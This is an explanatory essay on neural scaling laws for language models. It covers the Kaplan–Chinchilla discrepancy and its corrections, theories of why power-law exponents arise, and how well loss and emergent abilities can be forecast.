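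The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper for customers to use.

### A forecast made in advance

The best evidence that loss is predictable comes from GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and c is the floor, to models trained in the same way with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI predicted with high accuracy GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data.

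This is a much harder test than drawing a line through finished runs. But it is only one forecast, which OpenAI published after it had succeeded, and outsiders do not know how many other forecasts failed. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes how OpenAI developed its infrastructure and optimization methods to make small and large runs behave alike, because extensively tuning the largest model was not feasible. So the forecast supports the premise for a developer who has carefully worked out the training recipe, but it doesn't show that every large run will follow a curve.

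### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan's team at OpenAI and Hoffmann's team at DeepMind both found clean power laws, but they gave very different advice on how to use a compute budget. Hoffmann's team suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through was worse than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short training look less effective than it was.

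That explanation was plausible, but later experiments pointed elsewhere. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first imitated the older set-up and got an exponent close to 0.88, which matches one of the fits in the 2020 paper. They then corrected one thing at a time:

- Counting the computation in the network's last layer brought the exponent down to 0.699. In a small model this layer is far from negligible. With six layers of width 512 and GPT-2's vocabulary, a network has about 19 million parameters by Kaplan's count, and its last layer alone adds 26 million.
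- Shortening the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought it to 0.603. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the whole of the best training run for a very small model.
- Tuning the optimizer separately for each size brought it to 0.518, close to DeepMind's result.

They reached the last figure without lowering the learning rate at all during training, so the schedule that DeepMind had blamed cannot be essential. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) also traced much of the disagreement to how the OpenAI team counted parameters, combined with the small size of its models.

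None of these errors was visible in the fit. Kaplan's lines were straight over many orders of magnitude, but the errors affected small models more than large ones, which changed the lines' slopes. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence that its slope is right.

### An error in the correction

The Chinchilla formula, the team's third method, put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla on 20, as the other two methods recommended. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The original confidence interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

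There were two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. And the program that searched for the best-fitting values had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The new fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

This version recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommendation also holds when substantial errors are deliberately added to the model sizes.

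The forecasts are less robust than the advice. The old and new formulas predict nearly the same loss for Gopher (1.99 and 2.00) and for Chinchilla (1.94 and 1.97). For a model with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, divided between parameters and data in the same proportions, the old formula predicts 1.78 and the new one 1.86. The old prediction is below 1.82, the lowest loss any model could reach according to the new formula.

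The corrected formula also gives an idea of how much compute the bad advice of 2020 wasted. A model with 46 billion parameters, trained on 920 billion tokens, would match Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Researchers discovered this expensive mistake through more careful experiments, not through a theory. On this point the evidence favours those who thought measurement would be enough, although developers had paid for several very large models before anyone made the right measurements.

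### Curves that fit equally well

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how tightly the data determine the curve. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other values of its five constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one dataset and 146 on another. This was partly because the standard method often missed the best fit. But on artificial data, even two curves with fitting errors within 1 per cent of the best possible gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

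Much of the ambiguity comes from the floor, which no one can observe directly. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent for the same data is about 0.048 with a low floor and 0.074 with a high one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that errors at either end of the fitted range distort a forecast most, and the largest runs are the most expensive to repeat.

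The accuracy of predictions also depends on the choice of formula. In the tests that *Skaling* (2026) reports, the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. A hybrid of the Chinchilla and Kaplan formulas cut the error far outside the range by more than four fifths in one test, but by only about 6 per cent in another. Like astronomers before Newton, researchers have no agreed reason to prefer one formula over another.

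These results are compatible with OpenAI's success because the curves are so flat. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, a thousand times the compute lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.86, or by less than 6 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by a large factor about the compute needed to reach a certain loss and still be nearly right about the loss that a certain amount of compute will produce. This helps a company that has already fixed its budget, but is little help to one deciding whether to spend ten billion dollars or a hundred billion on the next improvement.

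### When the text runs out

All these formulas describe training on new text, and the supply of new text is finite. DeepMind estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens. A developer with fewer must repeat some to reach that total, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the original formula does not distinguish repeated tokens from new ones.

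Researchers have therefore fitted new formulas. One that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes replaces the number of tokens by an effective number:

D_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is how many times the developer repeats them after the first pass, and R* is a constant that researchers find by experiment. The first few repeats help nearly as much as fresh text. Later ones add less and less, and no amount of repetition makes the text equivalent to more than 1 + R* times as much fresh text.

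Even this is too optimistic if the model starts to memorize. If the effective number of tokens only rises, the predicted loss only falls, but the actual loss on new text can reach a minimum and then rise. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) mentions a more recent formula that captures this U-shape. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a single framework with three regimes, limited by compute, data or model size.

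These revisions are useful and suggest that the loss may be predictable under the new conditions too, but each required new training runs. A developer in 2022 who had only the Chinchilla formula could not have calculated how many times it was worth repeating the data, because the formula had no term for repetition and no theory supplied one.

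## Can anyone explain why scaling laws hold?

A developer who extends a fitted curve to a model a hundred times larger assumes that whatever produced the curve will still apply at that size. If nobody knows what produced it, the only way to check is to train the larger model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, point out that the fitted laws don't show when they will break down or whether the loss could fall faster. How fast it falls depends on the exponent. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, the avoidable part of the loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes about 64 times the compute. With an exponent of −1/5, it would take about 32 times.

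Some exponents are easy to explain. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) showed that as a model of fixed size trains on more data, its loss approaches the best that a model of that size can do. The remaining gap is random error from the choice of training examples, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The exponent is therefore 1, whatever the data or the architecture. But this holds only for a resource that is not the bottleneck. The exponent for the bottleneck resource depends on details of the data and the model, according to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024). Those are the exponents that matter to developers, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three distinct explanations for them.

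### The dimension of the data

Three months after OpenAI's scaling laws appeared, their lead author, Jared Kaplan, proposed an explanation with Utkarsh Sharma in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). A picture may consist of thousands of numbers, but pictures of faces vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle and the lighting. They call the number of these ways the intrinsic dimension, d.

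Suppose that a network has to approximate a smooth function of d variables, and that its N parameters let it cut the space into about N small cubes with sides of length s. Then N = s^(−d), or s = N^(−1/d). Common networks are made up of straight-line pieces, and a straight line misses a smooth curve by about s² over a distance s. The loss grows with the square of the error, so

L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

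Halving the loss takes twice as many parameters when d = 4 and about a thousand times as many when d = 40. By the same argument, the range of model sizes over which the law holds grows exponentially with d, though the law will stop sooner if the data run out or the loss reaches its floor. Sharma and Kaplan also suggested that data may vary slightly in further directions that only very large models can resolve, in which case the loss might start to fall more slowly.

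They tested the formula on "student" networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks, whose number of inputs they could choose. To measure d, they compared the distances from each point in the student's last layer to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when d is large. The measured dimension agreed almost exactly with 4/α, where α is the exponent for model size. The two disagreed for GPT-type language models, where the exponent of 0.076 implied 53 dimensions but they measured at least 90.

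This does not refute them, because they regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, which can be higher if the function is unusually simple. But it is a poor prediction, and it looks worse against later fits. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, 4/α is only about 11. Bahri and colleagues found the relationship "less clear" for image networks on standard datasets too. But the exponent changed when they added noise to the images or switched datasets, and stayed the same when they merged the categories into broader ones. This suggests that the inputs affect the exponent more than the labels do.

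### Skills in order of frequency

Text consists of discrete tokens, so it may not form a smooth space. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started instead from discrete skills, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises their three assumptions: a network learns separate skills, it learns the most useful ones first, and how often a skill is needed in text falls as a power law.

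Let the k-th most common skill matter for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and let each missing skill add a fixed amount to the loss on those tokens. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an avoidable loss proportional to

Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss falls as N^(−α). The smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. If a network also needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

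Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. They also used the gradients of language models to sort predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law implied by the models' scaling exponent. That exponent was probably too low. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) refitted the same losses, from six open Pythia models, and found that leaving out the floor had changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

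The predicted data exponent is also too low. If α is 0.348, the exponent should be about 0.26, but the corrected Chinchilla formula has 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In a variant that accounts for the speed of modern optimizers, the time needed to reach the n-th skill is proportional to n, which makes the two exponents equal. The exponents may therefore depend on the optimizer as well as the data.

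### The spectrum of the data

Theorists can calculate the loss exactly for models that predict with a weighted sum of fixed features and train only the weights. These include kernel methods and random-feature models, whose features come from an untrained random network. Very wide neural networks can behave the same way if their internal features hardly change during training.

In such a model, the exponent comes from the spectrum of the data, which lists how much the features vary in each direction, from most to least. Bahri and colleagues assumed that the variation in the i-th direction is i^(−(1+α)). A model with n features, or n training examples, captures roughly the first n directions. The variation in the remaining directions adds up to n^(−α), by the same sum as for the missing skills. Their experiments with random features on handwritten digits supported this.

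The explanations so far are more closely related than they look. Bahri and colleagues also showed that, for smooth kernels, the spectrum's α is proportional to 1/d, as in the argument from cubes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both the smooth space and the discrete skills as limiting cases of one model of how data are distributed. In each explanation, the data contain endlessly finer or rarer detail, and a larger model captures more of it.

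Exact solutions of models with fixed features let theorists vary one assumption at a time, but real language models do not have fixed features. Simon and colleagues note that models with fixed features often appear to need far more data than real networks do. Blake Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Cengiz Pehlevan have therefore solved models whose features change during training. Liu and Gore (2026) point out in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent in such models depends on the architecture, for example the number of layers, as well as the data.

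### Crowded features and peaked predictions

Two explanations from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology do not assume power laws in the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from how a language model represents features, as directions in an m-dimensional space, where m is the network's width. A model has far more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this overlap causes the error, the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. The frequencies determine the exponent only if the model represents the most common features without overlap and ignores the rest. In four families of open models, the team found strong superposition and losses that matched the prediction.

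A transformer with width m and ℓ layers has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If its depth grows in proportion to its width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348.

The group's second explanation concerns training time. A language model's last step, softmax, turns a score for each token into a probability by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total. To be nearly certain of a token, the model needs large differences between scores. Let z be the typical size of the scores. Liu and colleagues showed that when the correct predictions are sharply peaked, the loss falls as 1/z, so its gradient falls as 1/z². Training therefore slows down as it succeeds:

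dz/dτ ∝ 1/z², so z ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The derivation assumes nothing about the data except that the right predictions are peaked. It holds while z is large but still well below the value needed to fit the data. In the toy model, the last stretch is exponential, so progress would speed up when the power law ends.

When Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The mechanism fits these models less well than the exponent does. The scores in Pythia grew at about the predicted rate at first and then stopped, but the loss kept falling as τ^(−1/3). Liu and colleagues think the weights were rotating instead of growing, but they have only a heuristic argument that this gives the same exponent. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*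 (2026) finds that the softmax functions that select which earlier tokens a transformer draws on can also produce an exponent of 1/3.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

Explaining a known exponent is much easier than calculating one that nobody has measured. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a calculation, for models limited only by their data.

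They start from the correlation between tokens that are n places apart, which weakens as n^(−β). In a dataset of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect real ones only up to the distance n* at which n*^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which gives n* = P^(1/(2β)). They also need to know how much context helps. As a reader sees more of the preceding text, the uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, its avoidable loss is the uncertainty that remains at distance n*:

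avoidable loss ∝ n*^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

| | TinyStories (stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the model's reach takes about 3.4 times as much data and cuts the avoidable loss by about a fifth.

The team then trained transformers on subsets of both collections. Within the margins of error, the measured slope agreed with the prediction for all eight points on WikiText and for up to ten of the first twelve on TinyStories. They also plotted a separate curve for each context length. When they rescaled the axes using β and γ, the curves fell on top of one another, which is a harder test to pass than matching a single slope.

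This is impressive, since they fitted no constant to the slope. But the prediction relies partly on trained models as well as text. Nobody can count how often every long passage occurs, so they estimated γ from the losses of the models trained on the most data, though several architectures gave about the same value. The models in their experiments also reached back only a few tens of tokens, while leading models take in more than 100,000. On WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so by their formula the exponent should change once a model has enough data to reach further.

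### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the common assumption that the loss follows a power law because the data do. They trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, where each step is equally likely to go to any linked point. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one. When they varied model size, a power law fit the loss with an average squared error 7 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve. When they varied the amount of data, the error was 24 times smaller. They then made the data more like language in stages.

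| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The data thus affect the exponents even if they are not the source of the power law. The learner affects them too. A program that counts how often each point follows another would have a data exponent of 1 on the random walks, better than the transformer's 0.75.

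How the network is set up may also matter. On real text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 with standard settings and about 0.5 with muP. If that holds for large models, the best number of tokens per parameter should rise with compute rather than stay near 20. But the runs with muP also used a shorter context and smaller batches, so muP may not be the only cause of the difference. The team calls the evidence preliminary.

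### Are the exponents fixed?

Liu and Gore argue that for today's language models the exponents are always the same. They combine the results on width and training time with a third, that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ:

L = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

In a single pass through the data, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. For a network of the best shape, the avoidable loss then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of model size, the cube root of data and the sixth root of compute. Better data, architectures and optimizers would change only a, b and c. They could let a developer reach the same loss with less compute, but halving the avoidable loss would always take 64 times as much compute.

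The formula fits three families of models, including Chinchilla. This supports it less than it seems to, because Liu and Gore knew the exponents beforehand, and Mlodozeniec and Frei had shown that different constants can fit such data about equally well. For Pythia, Liu and Gore had to estimate the floor and the constants for width and depth from six models. Simon and colleagues had written two months earlier that the measured exponents do not appear to be simple fractions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also casts doubt on universal exponents, since exponents can depend on how people preprocess the data and on whether the network learns features. The random walks are not a counterexample, because a prediction spread evenly over about 13 next steps is not peaked. An exponent of 0.5 for small models on real text is harder to reconcile with a universal exponent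 of 1/3.

It is also unclear how an exponent of 1/3 for data fits with the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values belong to an early stage of training, when predictions are still fairly flat. The experiments also differed, since Cagnetta's team made sure that only the amount of data limited their models, while the softmax argument is about the number of training steps.

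In April 2026 Simon and colleagues concluded that no framework could robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings, and called such a prediction the decisive test. That still seems right. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) derives exact laws for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before. The laws closely matched experiments on two collections of real text, but Enoch and Dohmatob still write that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings". In their model the loss depends on how steeply token frequencies fall off, whereas under strong superposition the frequencies hardly matter. Many different assumptions lead to a power law, so finding one in the data does little to show which of them is right.

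Which explanation is right matters in practice, for example when new text runs out. Liu and Gore hold that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the amount of distinct text does. If so, a developer with a large and varied enough dataset might keep lowering the loss by reusing it. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, some correlations are lost in the noise of a finite sample and repetition cannot reveal them, so the model can learn them only from new text. In experiments with repeated data, each pass has helped less than the one before, which favours the second view, though Liu and Gore could reply that those datasets were too small.

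## Does a predictable loss tell what a model will be able to do?

A developer who knows that the next model's loss will be 1.94 still doesn't know whether the model will be able to check a company's tax return. The second premise of the argument against theory was that a lower loss brings the abilities people want. Hardly anyone disputes this if it only means that models generally become more capable as their loss falls, but the developer needs a way to work out from the loss which abilities the model will have.

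### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, and past some size it climbs well above. Anyone who extended the flat part of the line would have predicted no progress. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

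| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods in answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
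| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds are now out of date, and they were not fixed even at the time. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower them. Within a year Meta had a 13-billion-parameter model that was trained with less compute than the largest GPT-3 and beat it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

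OpenAI's researchers found that even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the task in the last row of the table. They suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times the compute and no such change, and the ability appeared. This supports scaling, but it also shows that experts could not tell from a flat performance curve whether more compute would help.

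### All or nothing

The best-known reply is that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) starts from a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If the answer has ten tokens, the errors are independent, and the grader gives no partial credit, then the model scores p¹⁰.

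| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score rises from almost zero to more than half. On a 100-question test, the first model would probably score zero, and the researchers would conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

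To test this explanation, Schaeffer and his co-authors had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens in each answer needed correcting, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. They then added many more questions to the test, and even the smallest model sometimes gave the exact answer, more often than by chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

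They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under one of two metrics. One accepts only an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. That figure alone proves little, since these may be the metrics that people use most. The rescoring is better evidence, because it changes the metric but not the model's answers. The team also produced jumps deliberately. They took a family of networks whose errors in reconstructing images shrank gradually, and counted only reconstructions with an error below some cutoff. The networks then seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

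Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument in 2022, when they found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among models that scored no better than chance. They added that this does not explain why the score jumps or let anyone predict the model size at which it will.

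### Jumps that people care about

For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the right one. An accountant has no use for a sum with most of its digits correct, since a single wrong digit can put it off by thousands. Wei said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

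The formula suggests a way to predict some of them. Since the accuracy in the example is p¹⁰, its negative logarithm is ten times the loss per token. If that loss falls as a power law, so does the negative logarithm of the accuracy, which is then a straight line on logarithmic axes even where the accuracy itself jumps suddenly. A forecaster can extend the line from small models if they get the answer right at least occasionally, since a model that never does gives no point to plot.

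Tasks with several steps behave in a similar way. Among the 19 models in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), those below a certain level of training compute scored almost zero, and scores rose sharply above it. In one part of the test, the last step was a simple division, which would not normally be considered an emergent ability. The proposed explanation is that small errors in the earlier steps add up, so a weaker model rarely finishes without a mistake.

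Some jumps in ability do not come from a lower loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A curve fitted to earlier scores could not have predicted this improvement, because it came from a change in the prompt.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a model's loss determines what it can do. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared these models, along with intermediate versions of the three that trained longest, on twelve tests. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it by being larger or by training longer.

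On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed.

Changing the metric did not remove the threshold. The probability that the models gave to the right exam answer stayed flat and then rose at the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of one quarter has a Brier score of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, and no model with a loss above the threshold did better. The early improvement came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning any right ones. So although a harsh metric can hide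 progress, a smooth one can improve when models are no better at identifying the right answer.

A threshold in the loss would be very useful to a forecaster. If η is the threshold and the loss for a given amount of data is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, the ability should appear at

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

η is hard to find. Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that crossed it, and they warn that losses from different text or different tokenizers are not comparable, so another developer cannot use their figure of 2.2. A small error in η also causes a large error in the estimate of compute. Suppose a developer expects an ability to appear when the loss is 0.10 above the floor, but it appears at 0.09. Since the avoidable loss falls roughly as the sixth root of compute, the developer will need almost twice as much compute as planned.

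Other evidence on whether the loss determines ability is mixed. The survey in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Du and colleagues answered that the models in those experiments had received further training on each task and were close to the lowest possible loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the architecture or the tokenizer changes, but adds that those abilities are often hard to know in advance. This seems to be the fairest reading of the evidence, and it means that a developer learns what models with a given loss can usually do by testing the first one to reach it.

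Chance may also affect when an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition differed only in their random seed, yet their results on longer sums fell into separate clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which has no cutoff. If large models behave like this, the size at which an ability first appears depends partly on luck, because large models are rarely trained more than once.

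All of this is compatible with a smooth overall loss. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops, one for each new skill. A network would then fail at a task that requires several rare skills until it had learned all of them.

### The record of forecasts

OpenAI made the first prominent forecast of an ability. Before GPT-4 had finished training, it registered predictions of how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* was

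−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

which is the straight line from the ten-token example, with compute C on the horizontal axis. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. The predictions for the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

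The result was impressive, but the method works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts. It therefore leaves out problems that the smaller models never solve, where a larger model would show a new ability. The same report also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to say whether a bet was worth making given the odds, even when the outcome suggests otherwise. Larger models had been doing worse at this, but GPT-4 did far better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

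*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps. Meta first fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The first step relied on models trained with at most 10²² operations, while the final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost 4,000 times as many. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. But the second step also used the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about a fiftieth of the final model's compute, so Meta already knew a good deal about how accuracy on this test responds to a lower loss. Nobody can fit such a curve for an ability that no existing model has.

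Schaeffer, who had blamed harsh metrics in 2023, found a further obstacle a year later. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), he, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with compute, and the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the available options, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

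Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.06, but raises that of a wrong option from 0.01 to 0.09. Its loss on the right answer has fallen, but it now picks the wrong one. Forecasting the test score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover. The Brier score does not solve the problem, because it depends on those probabilities too. Many people took the mirage paper as advice to use a smooth metric, but that is not enough for multiple-choice tests.

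Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed an earlier study that had trained many models and tested them on 46 tasks. Performance followed the simple curve that forecasters hope for on only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent). On the others it was too noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale or improved suddenly. The results also depended heavily on details of the set-up. One test of common sense showed an irregular trend in that study but a clean one in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. On a different task, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

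The 39 per cent figure applies to one collection of models and tasks, and some of the failures may be due to measurement. For example, one task that showed no trend in the second study had a visible trend in the first, because that study covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were notoriously hard to train until people learned how to do it.

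Later work is more encouraging. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted a power law for the negative logarithm of accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss. Their predictions on twelve benchmarks were off by 2 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on mathematical word problems. They argue that a two-step method adds the errors of one step to those of the other. However, the largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the models they fitted, and they excluded from the fits every run that scored within 5 points of chance. They were forecasting how fast an existing ability would improve, which is easier than forecasting a new one.

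Researchers can also forecast scores without choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned how scores change during training from the records of publicly available models. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. This supports the view that measurement can replace theory, but nobody understands how the forecasting network works either, and it may fail on a model unlike those it learned from.

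In one small case, knowing the mechanism behind an ability helped to predict it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when individual training runs of small models would acquire particular abilities by watching for internal changes known to come first. Howe then designed a language in which one of these changes was useful even without the ability. A rule based on that change alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability was blocked, while a rule that combined the changes in the way the mechanism requires gave none. But Howe had to know the mechanism beforehand, and nobody knows the mechanisms behind most abilities of large models.

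All these methods try to predict the results of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training causes large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute, and a forecast based on pretraining compute alone will miss these differences.

### Can the scaling hypothesis be wrong?

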